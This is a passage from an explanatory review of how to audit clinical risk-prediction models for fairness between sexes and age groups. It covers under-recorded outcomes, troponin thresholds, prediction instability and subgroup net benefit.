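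A stricter version of the defence is multicalibration, which requires calibration in many overlapping groups at once. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes an algorithm that adjusts the predictions until the average prediction in each combination of group and risk bin is within 0.01 of the observed frequency, ignoring combinations with less than 0.1% of the patients. This would catch the opposite errors on either side of age 75 if someone had listed those ages as groups. But it needs a lot of data. In a cohort of 100,000, the smallest combinations it checks would have 100 patients, and at a risk of 20% their observed frequency would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, four times the permitted difference. Even with enough patients, the algorithm can only match predictions to recorded outcomes.

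## Outcomes recorded differently by sex and age

A heart attack appears in a patient's record only if the patient seeks help, a doctor orders the right test and someone enters the diagnosis. If any of these steps fails more often for women than for men, the auditor compares predictions with records that omit a larger share of women's heart attacks. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because the extra records have the same errors.

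Suppose 100 women and 100 men have a disease, and doctors have recorded it in 70 of the women and 90 of the men. A model trained on such records finds 80% of the recorded cases and none of the others:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded cases | 70 | 90 |
| Recorded cases flagged | 56 | 72 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity against the record | 80% | 80% |
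| True sensitivity | 56% | 72% |

The audit finds no gap, but the true gap is 16 points.

Incomplete records can also make a fair model look unfair. Suppose another model flags 80 of the 100 true cases in each sex, whether or not they were recorded, along with 90 healthy people of each sex. Its actual positive predictive value is 47% in both sexes (80 of 170). Measured against the records, it is 33% in women and 42% in men, because 24 of the women it correctly flagged count as false alarms, compared with 8 of the men.

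Checking calibration within each sex doesn't avoid the problem. If doctors miss cases at random at these rates, then among people with a true risk of 20%, the disease appears in the records of 14% of the women and 18% of the men. A model that uses sex as an input will predict those two figures, and both will look perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 15%, it flags the men and not the women, although their true risk is the same.

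A model does not always repeat the omissions in its training data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with medical images in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the correct ones, then tested them all against correct labels. Accuracy mostly did not fall for the group with altered labels, because the models learned what the disease looks like from the other group. In one comparison by sex, accuracy fell significantly in the group whose labels were correct. The researchers think that model had learned separate patterns for each sex, which left it with less data for that group. But they chose which cases to relabel at random, whereas doctors are more likely to miss mild or unusual cases, and a model has fewer good examples of those to learn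 from.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The clearest demonstration of this problem concerns race, not sex or age. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial system that guided treatment decisions for millions of US patients. As Gao and Gronsbell (2025) summarise in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Care for Black patients cost less than care for White patients with a comparable burden of illness, because Black patients had poorer access to care and treatment. The system therefore selected too few Black patients for programmes that give high-risk patients extra help.

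This can happen even when the predictions are accurate. If two equally ill patients will cost $10,000 and $7,000 next year, a model that predicts both costs exactly has no error, but a programme for patients with predicted costs above $8,000 will admit only the first. The model would pass an audit of errors in predicted cost, and only a comparison with a separate measure of illness could show the harm. The same risk exists for sex and age whenever a model predicts the use of care, such as length of stay or the chance of an operation.

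The autism-screening models in *Label leakage unmasked* use a different stand-in for diagnosis. In the toddler data, a child counts as positive if and only if they score above 3 on a ten-item questionnaire, whatever a specialist would have diagnosed. An audit by sex can therefore show only whether a model agrees with the questionnaire equally often for girls and boys. If the questionnaire misses autistic girls more often than autistic boys, a model that copies it perfectly will miss the same girls, and the audit will show no gap.

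### Blood tests on everyone

To measure what doctors leave unrecorded, researchers need a test that everyone took, whether or not a doctor saw a reason for it. UK Biobank took blood from all its participants when they enrolled. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared the blood results of 186,449 participants with their medical records. They looked for three conditions: blood sugar in the diabetes range, poor kidney function on two markers, and haemoglobin low enough for anaemia. They counted a condition as recorded if the participant had reported it or the records contained a diagnosis or, for diabetes and anaemia, a relevant prescription.

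| Result in the disease range | Women | Already recorded | Men | Already recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 2,492 | 81.0% | 4,171 | 81.5% |
| Kidney disease | 943 | 63.9% | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Anaemia | 5,259 | 40.3% | 2,341 | 33.6% |

Doctors had recorded kidney disease less often in women than in men, by 8 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 12), but anaemia less often in men, by about 7 points (4 to 9). For kidney disease, a model that found 80% of the recorded cases and no others would have a true sensitivity of 51% in women and 58% in men. For anaemia, its true sensitivity would be 32% in women and 27% in men. These gaps between the sexes are much smaller than in the invented example, but the low sensitivities are a problem for both.

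Jeong and colleagues also trained models on the records and on the blood results, with the same inputs, and evaluated both against the blood results of people with no recorded diagnosis. If the 10% of people with the highest scores were tested, the models trained on records would find 26% fewer people with unrecorded diabetes than the models trained on blood results, 23% fewer with kidney disease and 29% fewer with anaemia. For anaemia, the model trained on records would find 12% of the unrecorded men, compared with 23% for the model trained on blood results. The published totals imply about 26% and 34% for women. Among people under 55, the figures were 25% and 43%. Training on records therefore reduced detection most among men and younger people, although the model trained on blood results still did worse in men than in women.

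Later diagnoses are not a safe substitute for measurements at enrolment. One of the anaemia models, trained to predict diagnosis within five years, ranked first of four when the researchers scored the models against later diagnoses, but last when they scored them against haemoglobin at enrolment. The two scoring methods agreed much better for diabetes, which doctors recorded within five years in 81% of the people they had initially missed.

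A single blood result is an imperfect standard too. Of 452 people with unrecorded anaemia who had a second test a few years later, only 26% were still in the anaemia range. About 80% of the unrecorded cases were mild, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis. Within five years, doctors had recorded diabetes in 78% of the women they had missed and 83% of the men, but the women's blood sugar was closer to the threshold, and adjusting for that removed most of the difference. Borderline cases don't fully explain why the model trained on records found fewer cases. When the researchers counted only more severe anaemia, it found 48% fewer cases instead of 29%.

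### Heart attacks in women

Doctors diagnose most heart attacks partly from troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Healthy men have higher levels than healthy women, so a single threshold for both sexes can miss heart attacks in women. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 1,126 consecutive patients with suspected heart attacks in Edinburgh. The hospital treated patients according to its usual test, which had a threshold of 50 ng/L for everyone. The researchers also ran a more sensitive test, with thresholds of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men, and hid the results from the treating doctors. Two cardiologists then independently reviewed each patient's clinical information.

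According to the sensitive test, 111 women and 131 men had the common type of heart attack, in which an artery to the heart is usually blocked. The usual test had detected 55 of the women (50%) and 117 of the men (89%). A hypothetical model that found 80% of the heart attacks the usual test detected, and none of the others, would have a sensitivity of 80% in both sexes when judged against the hospital's own diagnoses. Judged against the cardiologists' diagnoses, its sensitivity would be 40% in women and 71% in men.

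The size of this gap depends heavily on the standard. With the sensitive test and one threshold of 26 ng/L for both sexes, 80 women and 142 men were diagnosed with heart attacks, and the usual test had caught 69% of the women's and 82% of the men's. Shah and colleagues could not independently prove which standard was right, but they could check the patients' outcomes. Within a year, 25% of the women whose heart attacks only the sensitive test found had died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of the women whose heart attacks both tests found and 4% of the women without one. The 25% figure is imprecise because it is based on 14 deaths or repeat attacks among 56 women, but it suggests that the missed cases were serious.

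A later and much larger trial, *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, introduced the sensitive test at ten hospitals and included 48,282 patients. The new test identified heart muscle injury in 42% more women and 6% more men than the old one. If the new thresholds are right, the old test had found about 70% of the injuries in women and 94% in men, close to the invented example. Better detection did not clearly help the women. Among women with an injury, the share who had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year was 18% before the change and 17% after it, and the adjusted comparison was consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

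*Sex and ethnic differences in unrecognized myocardial infarctions* (Hummel, van Oortmerssen and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amsterdam, examined heart tracings from 21,614 people for signs of an old heart attack and found little difference between the sexes. Among people with such signs or a known heart attack, 37 of 176 women (21.0%) and 58 of 315 men (18.4%) did not know they had had one. The interval for the 2.6-point gap runs from about −5 to +10, which rules out a gap as large as Edinburgh's but not a moderate one. The study also measures something different, because heart tracings mostly show large old attacks and only survivors could take part.

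Many heart attacks in older people go unrecorded. According to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, magnetic resonance scans of everyone over 70 would find an unrecognised heart attack in about one in five. Most of these heart attacks are small, so an auditor would have to decide whether a model should have predicted them.

Questionnaires are a weaker check. *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis* (Mostafa, Sayed and colleagues, 2025) used US survey data from 2001 to 2020 to find people whose answers suggested angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. Of those, 551 of 727 women (76%) and 323 of 521 men (62%) had no diagnosis of heart disease. The published odds ratio of 2.61 seems to be higher than these shares imply because it compares undiagnosed people with everyone who had a diagnosis, whether or not their answers suggested angina.

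The questionnaire also has a reported specificity of 97%, which would produce about 1,000 false positives among the 35,618 people aged 40 or over in the survey. Only 1,248 people screened positive, so most of them may not have had angina. Mostafa and colleagues partly address this by looking at people who later died of heart disease. Women in that group were still more likely to have been undiagnosed, with an odds ratio of 3.02, but the interval is wide (1.18 to 7.75).

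### Treatment offered to women and men

Many models predict a combined outcome that includes a treatment, such as a heart attack or an operation to open a blocked artery, so the recorded outcome depends on whom doctors choose to treat. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026) reviews 41 studies published from 2018 to 2023 that compared the care of female and male patients. Of the 38 that used existing records, 33 found a statistically significant difference. Women were offered invasive procedures less often, and when doctors treated them with drugs instead, the drugs followed guidelines less often. In one study of heart attacks, women's adjusted odds of having an X-ray of the heart's arteries were 0.66 times men's.

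Counting significant results shows how common differences are but not how large. The differences also varied in direction. Women with dementia were more likely than men to get drugs for it. One study found no difference on 19 measures of diabetes care. Veenhuizen and O'Malley write that they cannot tell whether the differences come from inequity or another cause, such as patients' preferences. Nine of the 38 studies did not adjust for any other characteristics.

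Adjusting for age is important when comparing the care of women and men. *Sex differences in quality indicator attainment for myocardial infarction* covers 691,290 hospital admissions for heart attack in England and Wales. For one common type of heart attack, 24.2% of women and 36.7% of men had timely X-rays of their arteries. But the women's median age was 77 and the men's 67, and doctors may be more cautious about invasive tests in older patients. An auditor who used such a procedure as the outcome would have trouble separating the effects of sex, age and illness, even with this many admissions.

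### Patients who never enter the audit

The outcome is often unknown because nobody tested for it. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) defines disparate censorship as a difference between groups in the share of patients tested. It calls a group undertested if its patients must have a higher risk than others to get a test. Either can occur without the other. If doctors test 30% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, there is no disparate censorship, but older patients may still be undertested if their risks are higher. Undertesting distorts an audit less if the untested patients do not have the disease.

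An auditor can count untested patients as healthy or leave them out, and either choice can distort the result. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* shows both distortions. The researchers tested a model that detects heart disease from heart tracings, using hospital ultrasound reports as the standard. For a leaking aortic valve and for fluid around the heart, most reports left the relevant field empty. Counting empty fields as healthy made the model look better, because every low score it gave those patients counted as correct. Using only the completed fields made it look worse, because doctors tend to fill them in when they already suspect a problem, and such patients are harder to tell apart. The researchers treat the two estimates as bounds on the true performance. An auditor could calculate the same bounds for each sex,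 but would learn little about the gap between the sexes if the bounds were far apart.

Leaving out people with missing data has a similar effect. Suppose an audit excludes patients with incomplete blood tests, and these patients account for 30% of the events in older patients and 10% in younger ones. The model finds 80% of the events among the remaining patients in both age groups, but would find only 50% among those excluded. The audit shows equal sensitivity by age, but the true figures are 71% for older patients and 77% for younger ones. Loss to follow-up can hide a gap in the same way if the people lost are sicker than those who stay.

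Even studies designed to correct recorded outcomes have this weakness. Jeong and colleagues could use only the 186,449 of UK Biobank's 502,367 participants who had continuous general practice records, and those participants are healthier and better off than the general population. Mostafa and colleagues had information on deaths for only 1,403 of the 3,900 people in their analysis. The simulation of missing hospital patients in the previous section showed that a model can look perfectly calibrated among the people who remain.

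### What better outcomes cost

The easiest remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far the result could change if the record is wrong. In the invented example, the model flagged 56 of the 70 recorded cases in women and 72 of the 90 in men. If it finds a share u of the unrecorded cases in both sexes, true sensitivity is 0.56 + 0.3u in women and 0.72 + 0.1u in men, and the gap is 0.16 − 0.2u. The model stays within a 10-point tolerance only if it finds at least 30% of the cases that doctors missed. If u can differ between the sexes, the true gap could be anywhere from 26 points in the men's favour to 14 in the women's. The analysis requires an estimate of how many cases are missing in each sex, which has to come from studies like those above.

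A more reliable remedy is to have clinicians review a sample of patients and decide who had the disease. Gao and Gronsbell report that labelling one hospital discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often involves several clinicians. An equivalence test with a 10-point margin needs about 294 events in each sex, which at a prevalence of 10% means reviewing about 5,880 patients. At 10 minutes each, one reviewer would need 980 hours, and having a second reviewer assess every patient would double that. Reviewers who read only the existing notes will also miss diseases that nobody investigated.

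Gao and Gronsbell developed a method to reduce this work. Clinicians label a random sample of patients. For each group, the auditor then fits a regression that estimates a patient's probability of having the disease from the model's prediction and other recorded information, and applies it to everyone the clinicians did not label. The estimated sensitivity is the sum of these probabilities among flagged patients divided by the sum among all patients. If the regression includes both the predicted risk and the flag, the estimate approaches the true sensitivity as the labelled sample grows, even if the rest of the regression is wrong.

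In two audits, one of health records and one of medical images, the method cut the variance by about half. This has the same effect as doubling the number of labelled patients, so it might reduce the 980 hours to about 490. But the labelled patients have to be a random sample, because using patients whom doctors had already chosen to test would bring back the selection problem.

Auditors can also choose an outcome that depends less on access to care, such as a blood test given to everyone. Such a test also helps with training. Jeong and colleagues trained models on recorded cases plus people with disease-range blood results. Models trained on recorded cases alone found 8% to 20% fewer unrecorded cases. But few health systems test everyone, and research cohorts that do may not resemble a clinic's patients.

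Death is nearly always recorded, but it is rarer than the disease and depends on treatment. In the Edinburgh study, 27 of the 111 women with heart attacks died or had another within a year, as did 27 of the 131 men. An audit that used this outcome instead of the original heart attack would have about a quarter as many events in women, and the interval around the gap in sensitivity would be about twice as wide. If women get less treatment and die more often as a result, the outcome would reflect both the severity of their disease and the quality of their care.

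## Reliability for individual patients and benefit from decisions

Nearly equal error rates in women and men do not show how reliable a prediction is for one patient or whether acting on it would do her any good, even if the auditor has correct outcomes for thousands of people. For example, a woman with a predicted risk of 12% might have been given a different risk if the researchers had happened to recruit different patients.

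### How far one patient's risk moves

Researchers fit a model to one sample from a larger population. Another sample of the same size would have given slightly different coefficients, and so a different predicted risk for the same patient. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) defines this difference as individual-level instability.

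Researchers seldom have a second sample, so they simulate one. They draw patients at random from the original sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some patients then appear several times and others not at all. The researchers repeat every step of model building on the new set and use the resulting model to predict the risk of each original patient. After several hundred rounds, each patient has several hundred predicted risks.

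*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) summarises these risks with two numbers per patient. The interval width is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the patient's risks. The decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of refitted models in which one model flags the patient and the other does not. If a share q of the models flags the patient, the flip rate is about 2q(1 − q). It is 32% when 80% of the models flag the patient and peaks at 50% when half of them do.

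Predictions can be much less stable in one group than in another even when the gap in sensitivity is small. In the running example, the model flags 80 of the 100 women with the event and 76 of the 100 men. Suppose researchers refit the model on many new samples of patients, and every refitted model flags the same 76 men. Among the women, every refitted model flags the same 60, and each of the other 40 is flagged by half of the models. Sensitivity in women still averages 80%, and the average gap remains 4 points. But for those 40 women, the flag depends on which patients the researchers recruited, and an audit of one fitted model cannot detect this.

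Daza-Arana, Liscano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sarcopenia*, measured how stable their model's predictions were for 130 adults in Colombia who still had symptoms at least 12 weeks after COVID-19. The model uses eight predictors, including fatigue, sleep quality, grip strength, age and sex, to identify people with any limitation in daily functioning. The researchers calculated that they needed 566 participants for a model with eight predictors. When they refitted the model on 500 resamples, a participant's predicted risk moved by 7 percentage points on average. At their 70% threshold, 39 of the 130 participants (30%) changed classification in more than 20% of the resamples. The researchers conclude that nobody should use the model for individual decisions.

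Their audit by sex gave an AUC of 0.643 (95% interval 0.451 to 0.821) in one sex and 0.746 (0.612 to 0.875) in the other. The published prevalences are consistent with groups of 40 and 90 people. With groups of that size, the interval around the AUC gap runs from about −0.12 to 0.33, so the audit does not show whether the model ranks patients equally well in both sexes.

The equalized odds difference between the sexes was 0.318, well above the tolerance of 0.10 used by Daza-Arana and colleagues. They call this difference robust because its interval, 0.13 to 0.53, excludes zero. As in the ankle study, that is weak support because the measure cannot be negative. With these numbers of patients, a model with equal error rates would show a difference of about 0.15 by chance. A difference of 0.318 would be unusual for such a model, so some of the gap is probably real.

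The 30% figure covers both sexes together. Calculating it separately for each sex would take almost no extra work, because the refitted models already exist, and would show whether predictions are less dependable for the smaller group.

### Different predictions from equally good models

Even on the same patients, training a neural network twice gives two different models, because training starts from random values and processes the data in a random order. Miller and Blume tested how much this matters by training each of several kinds of model 100 times, on either 500 or 5,000 patients. They used simulated data and the heart-attack trial that Neher and Wolfson searched for badly served groups.

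In the simulated data with 500 training patients, average accuracy was between 72.4% and 73.8% for every kind of model, so the models would look equivalent in a conventional comparison. But the risk predicted for the same person varied much more with neural networks than with logistic regression. Changing only the random elements of training moved the networks' predictions about as much as drawing a new set of training patients. In the simulation, predictions varied most for people at intermediate risk. For a heart score that depends heavily on age, those would mostly be people in the middle age bands, where the sex gaps in flagging were also largest.

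The advice to prefer simple models has limits. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of several medical tasks, also found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave conflicting predictions for the same patient. But in that study, larger and more flexible models disagreed less because they were more accurate. Flexibility helps when it improves accuracy, which is compatible with Miller and Blume's advice to choose the more stable model when accuracy is about the same.

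Stable predictions can still be wrong. A model that gives every patient the average risk hardly changes between refits, and a model that always underestimates risk in older women can also be stable. An auditor should therefore check calibration in each group as well as stability.

### Equal precision for girls and boys

Researchers can estimate the precision of predictions before they fit a model. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, do this for models that predict a quantity by linear regression. The 95% confidence interval around the prediction for a person with characteristics x has the width

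2 × 1.96 × √( x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n )

Here n is the number of people used to develop the model, and I is Fisher's unit information matrix, which measures how much information one participant adds, on average, about the coefficients. Intervals are wider for people who resemble fewer of the participants.

As an example, Whittle and colleagues use age, height and sex to predict forced expiratory volume, the amount of air a person can blow out forcefully, in 654 people aged 3 to 19. The mean interval width is 0.122 litres in females (range 0.091 to 0.309) and 0.125 litres in males (0.089 to 0.236). They find this reassuring about fairness between the sexes, but note that precision is only one aspect of fairness.

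The widths are similar for girls and boys largely because the dataset has similar numbers of each. For a child of average age and height for their sex, the formula reduces to 3.92 × σ/√m, where σ is the typical distance between predicted and actual values (0.416 litres) and m is the number of children of that sex. With 318 girls and 336 boys, this gives 0.091 litres for girls and 0.089 for boys, which match the lowest widths in the published ranges. If only 65 of the 654 children had been girls, the widths would have been about 0.20 for an average girl and 0.07 for an average boy.

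Intervals of equal width are not necessarily equally accurate, because the method assumes that predictions are unbiased and well calibrated. Suppose lung function stops growing at a younger age in girls, but the model uses the same straight line for age in both sexes. Its predictions for older girls would then be too high, but the intervals around them would be no wider.

The intervals also describe the average for children of the same age, height and sex, not the individual child. An interval meant to contain one child's actual value is about 1.63 litres wide. A child with a predicted volume of 2.64 litres, the mean in this dataset, could easily have an actual volume anywhere from 1.8 to 3.5 litres. The width would still be 1.629 litres with a development sample of 100 million, because children of the same age, height and sex differ in ways the model does not include. The calculation uses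 one value of σ for everyone, so it would not show a difference between the sexes in that variation either.

The averages also hide the least precise predictions. Under an older sample-size rule, 237 participants would have been enough, but the intervals around the predictions would have had a mean width of 0.206 litres and a maximum of 0.513 litres. Whittle and colleagues wanted no interval wider than 0.3 litres, which requires 694 participants. With the 654 available, the only intervals wider than that are for girls.

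### Subgroups in which models disagree

A hospital choosing between two models with similar overall performance might want to know which patients the choice affects most. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, proposes an index for ranking subgroups by this. It combines the difference between the two models' AUCs in a subgroup with the subgroup's death rate:

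V = 0.25 D + 0.25 S + 0.5 D × S

D is the AUC difference divided by 0.30, and S is 1 − e^(−3 × death rate). A subgroup is high priority only if, after correction for multiple tests, V is significantly above 0.25 and the AUC difference is significantly above 0.05. The argument for the index holds only if both models have an overall AUC within 0.02 of the best available model's.

Adu Bonsu applied it to a random forest and a logistic regression that predict death in hospital, using records of more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions and 158 subgroups. The models' overall AUCs were 0.802 and 0.753. Adu Bonsu acknowledges that the difference of 0.049 exceeds the 0.02 limit, so the results mainly show where a better model outperforms a worse one. The AUC difference was clearly above 0.05 in nine subgroups, eight of which consisted of patients with a cardiac diagnosis. The nine included men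 with a cardiac diagnosis but not women with one. There were only about half as many of these women, so their absence is not evidence that the models have similar AUCs for them.

The highest index, 0.307 (interval 0.218 to 0.397), was for 581 cardiac patients aged 80 or over. No subgroup met the full rule, and this one was too small to do so. Power could be calculated for 156 subgroups. Only 57 of them had adequate power, and none of those 57 was defined by three characteristics.

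The index rises with the death rate even when the models agree perfectly, so older groups start nearer the top of the ranking. With no disagreement, a death rate of 17%, like that of the oldest intensive-care patients in Boston, gives a V of 0.10, while a rate of 6% gives 0.04. The ranking was also unstable. The index in one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.032) with the AUC differences in another part. In simulations with 25 patients and no true difference, the procedure still found a difference 61% of the time.

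An AUC difference can also miss disagreements between models that patients would notice. Two models may both have an AUC of 0.80 in older women and still flag different women. The decision flip rate between the two models would measure how often this happens.

### Net benefit for women and men

Net benefit counts what a model's flags achieve. At a threshold t, in a group of N patients,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / N

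The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of a correct flag. At a threshold t of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of one correct flag.

Suppose the model in the running example also flags 180 of the 900 patients of each sex who do not have the event. In women, the 180 false alarms cancel out 20 of the 80 correct flags, which leaves a net benefit of 60 per 1,000. In men, the net benefit is 76 − 20, or 56 per 1,000. The model has the same net benefit in women as a test that finds 60 of the events and raises no false alarms. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and so does flagging everyone here, because the 900 false alarms cancel out all 100 correct flags.

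The sensitivity gap stays at 4 points if the number of false alarms in men changes, but the benefit does not:

| Group | Events flagged | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 60 |
| Men, same false positive rate | 76 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 56 |
| Men, rate 10 points higher | 76 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 46 |
| Men, rate 40 points higher | 76 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 16 |

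An auditor who compared only sensitivity would pass all three versions for men. The version in the third row would also pass a 10-point tolerance on the false positive rate, although men get 23% less benefit than women. A large sensitivity gap can also be nearly harmless. If the model flagged 66 of the men's events and raised only 90 false alarms, it would fail on sensitivity by 14 points, but its net benefit would be 56 per 1,000, the same as in the second row.

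Estimating net benefit takes as many patients as estimating other measures. In the example, the 95% interval for the gap of 4 per 1,000 runs from about −20 to +28, so 2,000 patients are too few to tell which sex benefits more. A positive net benefit for a group is weak evidence that any one member's prediction is reliable. In the post-COVID study, net benefit at the 70% threshold was about 25 per 100 after correction for choosing the threshold on the same data, but almost a third of the participants had unstable classifications.

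Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, explain why AUC can miss such differences. AUC measures how good decisions would be if the model's calibration were corrected first, but doctors may use the model without that correction. They also show that a decision at a single threshold does not require perfect calibration. If the threshold is 10%, patients with a predicted risk above 10% need a true risk above 10%, and patients with a predicted risk below it need a true risk below 10%. Predicting a 70% risk for a woman whose true risk is 50% does not change the decision, but predicting 12% for a man whose true risk is 8% flags him unnecessarily. A calibration audit by sex is therefore most useful near the threshold. If clinics use several thresholds, or if prevalence changes, the model has to be calibrated over a wider range.

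### Comparing benefit when prevalence differs

The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, since a perfect model finds every event and raises no false alarms. If an outcome occurs in 2% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, the maximum is 20 per 1,000 younger patients and 200 per 1,000 older patients. Flagging nobody gives a net benefit of zero in both groups, although older patients lose far more from it.

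Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace this problem to a term that the usual formula leaves out. The term depends on prevalence but not on the model, so it cancels when analysts compare two models in the same patients. It does not cancel when they compare two groups of patients. The researchers put it back:

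subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / N

Here π is the prevalence, and λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents in a correctly flagged patient. A value of 1 means that nobody in the group suffers the outcome, and 0 means that everybody does and nobody is treated. If treatment prevents half the harm, a perfect model raises the younger group's value from 0.98 to 0.99 and the older group's from 0.80 to 0.90, which halves the gap from 0.18 to 0.09.

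They tried this on two models built from UK Biobank data, comparing ethnic groups and levels of deprivation instead of sexes or age bands. The first predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors can refer people at high risk to a lifestyle programme. The threshold was 15%, and λ was 0.58, from a trial of such a programme. The results are per 10,000 people:

| Group | Nobody referred | Model that includes ethnicity |
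|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

Every group benefited, and the gap in benefit between the white and Asian groups fell from 421 to 373, a reduction of 48 (interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian people and gave them 32 less benefit than the model that included it (interval 16 to 49). Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but left both groups worse off than referring nobody, so a smaller gap in benefit, like a smaller gap in error rates, can come from harming every group.

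The second model selects people for lung cancer scans at a threshold of 1.5%, with λ set at 0.20. Scanning raised the figure for the most deprived fifth by 5.0 per 10,000 (4.2 to 5.8), from 9,933 to 9,938, and the gap between the most and least deprived fell from 42 to 38.

At that threshold, the model selected nearly 5% of people. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues asked what would happen if the health service could scan only 3% or 1%. The service would have to raise the threshold for some people. It could choose the thresholds that give the greatest total benefit, or it could keep the threshold for the most deprived people closer to 1.5% and raise it further for everyone else. With scans for 3%, this choice changed the total benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000 and the benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2. With scans for 1%, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8.

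If each group holds a fifth of the people, a gain of 4.2 per 10,000 for the most deprived and a loss of 0.8 overall mean that the other four groups lose about 2 per 10,000 on average. The researchers present this as a decision for policymakers, who could also pay for more scans. With enough scans, each group can have the threshold and model that serve it best, so no trade-off is necessary.

Applying this approach to sex and age raises difficulties that mostly don't arise in the two examples. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues want developers to raise net benefit in the subgroup where it is lowest. For most diseases of later life, that will be the oldest patients, simply because the disease is common among them. Applying the rule strictly would give them scarce places even if younger patients would gain more from treatment. The method allows a different λ and threshold for each group, but this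 helps only if trials have measured how well the treatment works at each age.

The result also depends on which outcomes are recorded. In the earlier example of incomplete records, doctors had recorded 70 of the women's 100 cases and 90 of the men's. With 1,000 patients of each sex, the result would be 0.93 for women and 0.91 for men even without a model, so women would appear better off although both groups had the same number of cases. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct for unequal measurement errors.

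### What happens when clinicians use a model

Net benefit assumes that doctors act on every flag and that the treatment works as expected. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates model fairness, which is similar performance across groups, from outcome fairness, which concerns patients' health when clinicians use the model. Either can occur without the other, because staff may compensate for a model that works badly in older patients or respond unequally to one that works equally well across groups.

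If doctors act on 70% of the running example's flags in women and 90% of those in men, then 56 women and 68 men get treatment out of the 100 patients of each sex who have the event. The treated share is 12 points higher in men, even though the model is 4 points more sensitive in women. Hoche and colleagues distinguish automation bias, in which staff rely too much on a prediction, from dismissal bias, in which they ignore it, often because they have seen too many false alarms. If a model raises more false alarms in one sex, staff may learn to ignore its flags for that sex, including the correct ones.

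Evidence on patients' outcomes by sex or age after clinicians start using a prediction model is hard to find. A PubMed search found no trials published since 2025 that report these outcomes, though a single search can easily miss some. The troponin trial is a useful parallel from diagnostic testing, because finding many more heart injuries in women barely changed their outcomes.

Few trials are likely to be conclusive, partly because they need so many patients. Suppose a model reduces the share of patients with a bad outcome from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial needs about 6,400 patients, half of them treated without the model. Detecting a 2-point difference between the model's effect in women and its effect in men takes about four times as many, or 26,000, because each effect is estimated from only half the patients, and the difference between them carries the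 uncertainty of both. Trials that randomise whole hospitals need even more.

Hoche and colleagues' example does not follow patients through to their outcomes. They built a model from intensive-care records in Bern to warn staff that a patient's circulation may fail within 12 hours. In their test data, it missed 23 more failures per 1,000 men than per 1,000 women with the same number of failures. They consider this difference statistically significant but small enough to be ethically acceptable. They also accept lower sensitivity in patients under 65 because they judge a missed warning to be less dangerous for younger people. Records of what happened to patients who received no warning could test this clinical judgement.

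### Gaps that change after deployment

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using data from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area. The model performed about equally well in both sexes, but its performance varied with age. Such a result can go out of date as patients, treatments and record systems change. For example, alerts from a sepsis model at 24 US hospitals rose by 43% in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic.

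Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked gaps by sex in models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on 1.57 million operations. They did not audit by age. At the start, specificity was 9 to 13 percentage points higher in women than in men. Sensitivity was 14 points lower in women for readmission and 18 points lower for pneumonia. All three outcomes were less common in women, so a single threshold would produce gaps in these directions even if the predicted risks were accurate.

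The gaps in accuracy and specificity widened over the decade in all three models. In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap narrowed because calibration got worse in men and stayed about the same in women. An auditor who tracked only that gap would have reported an improvement.

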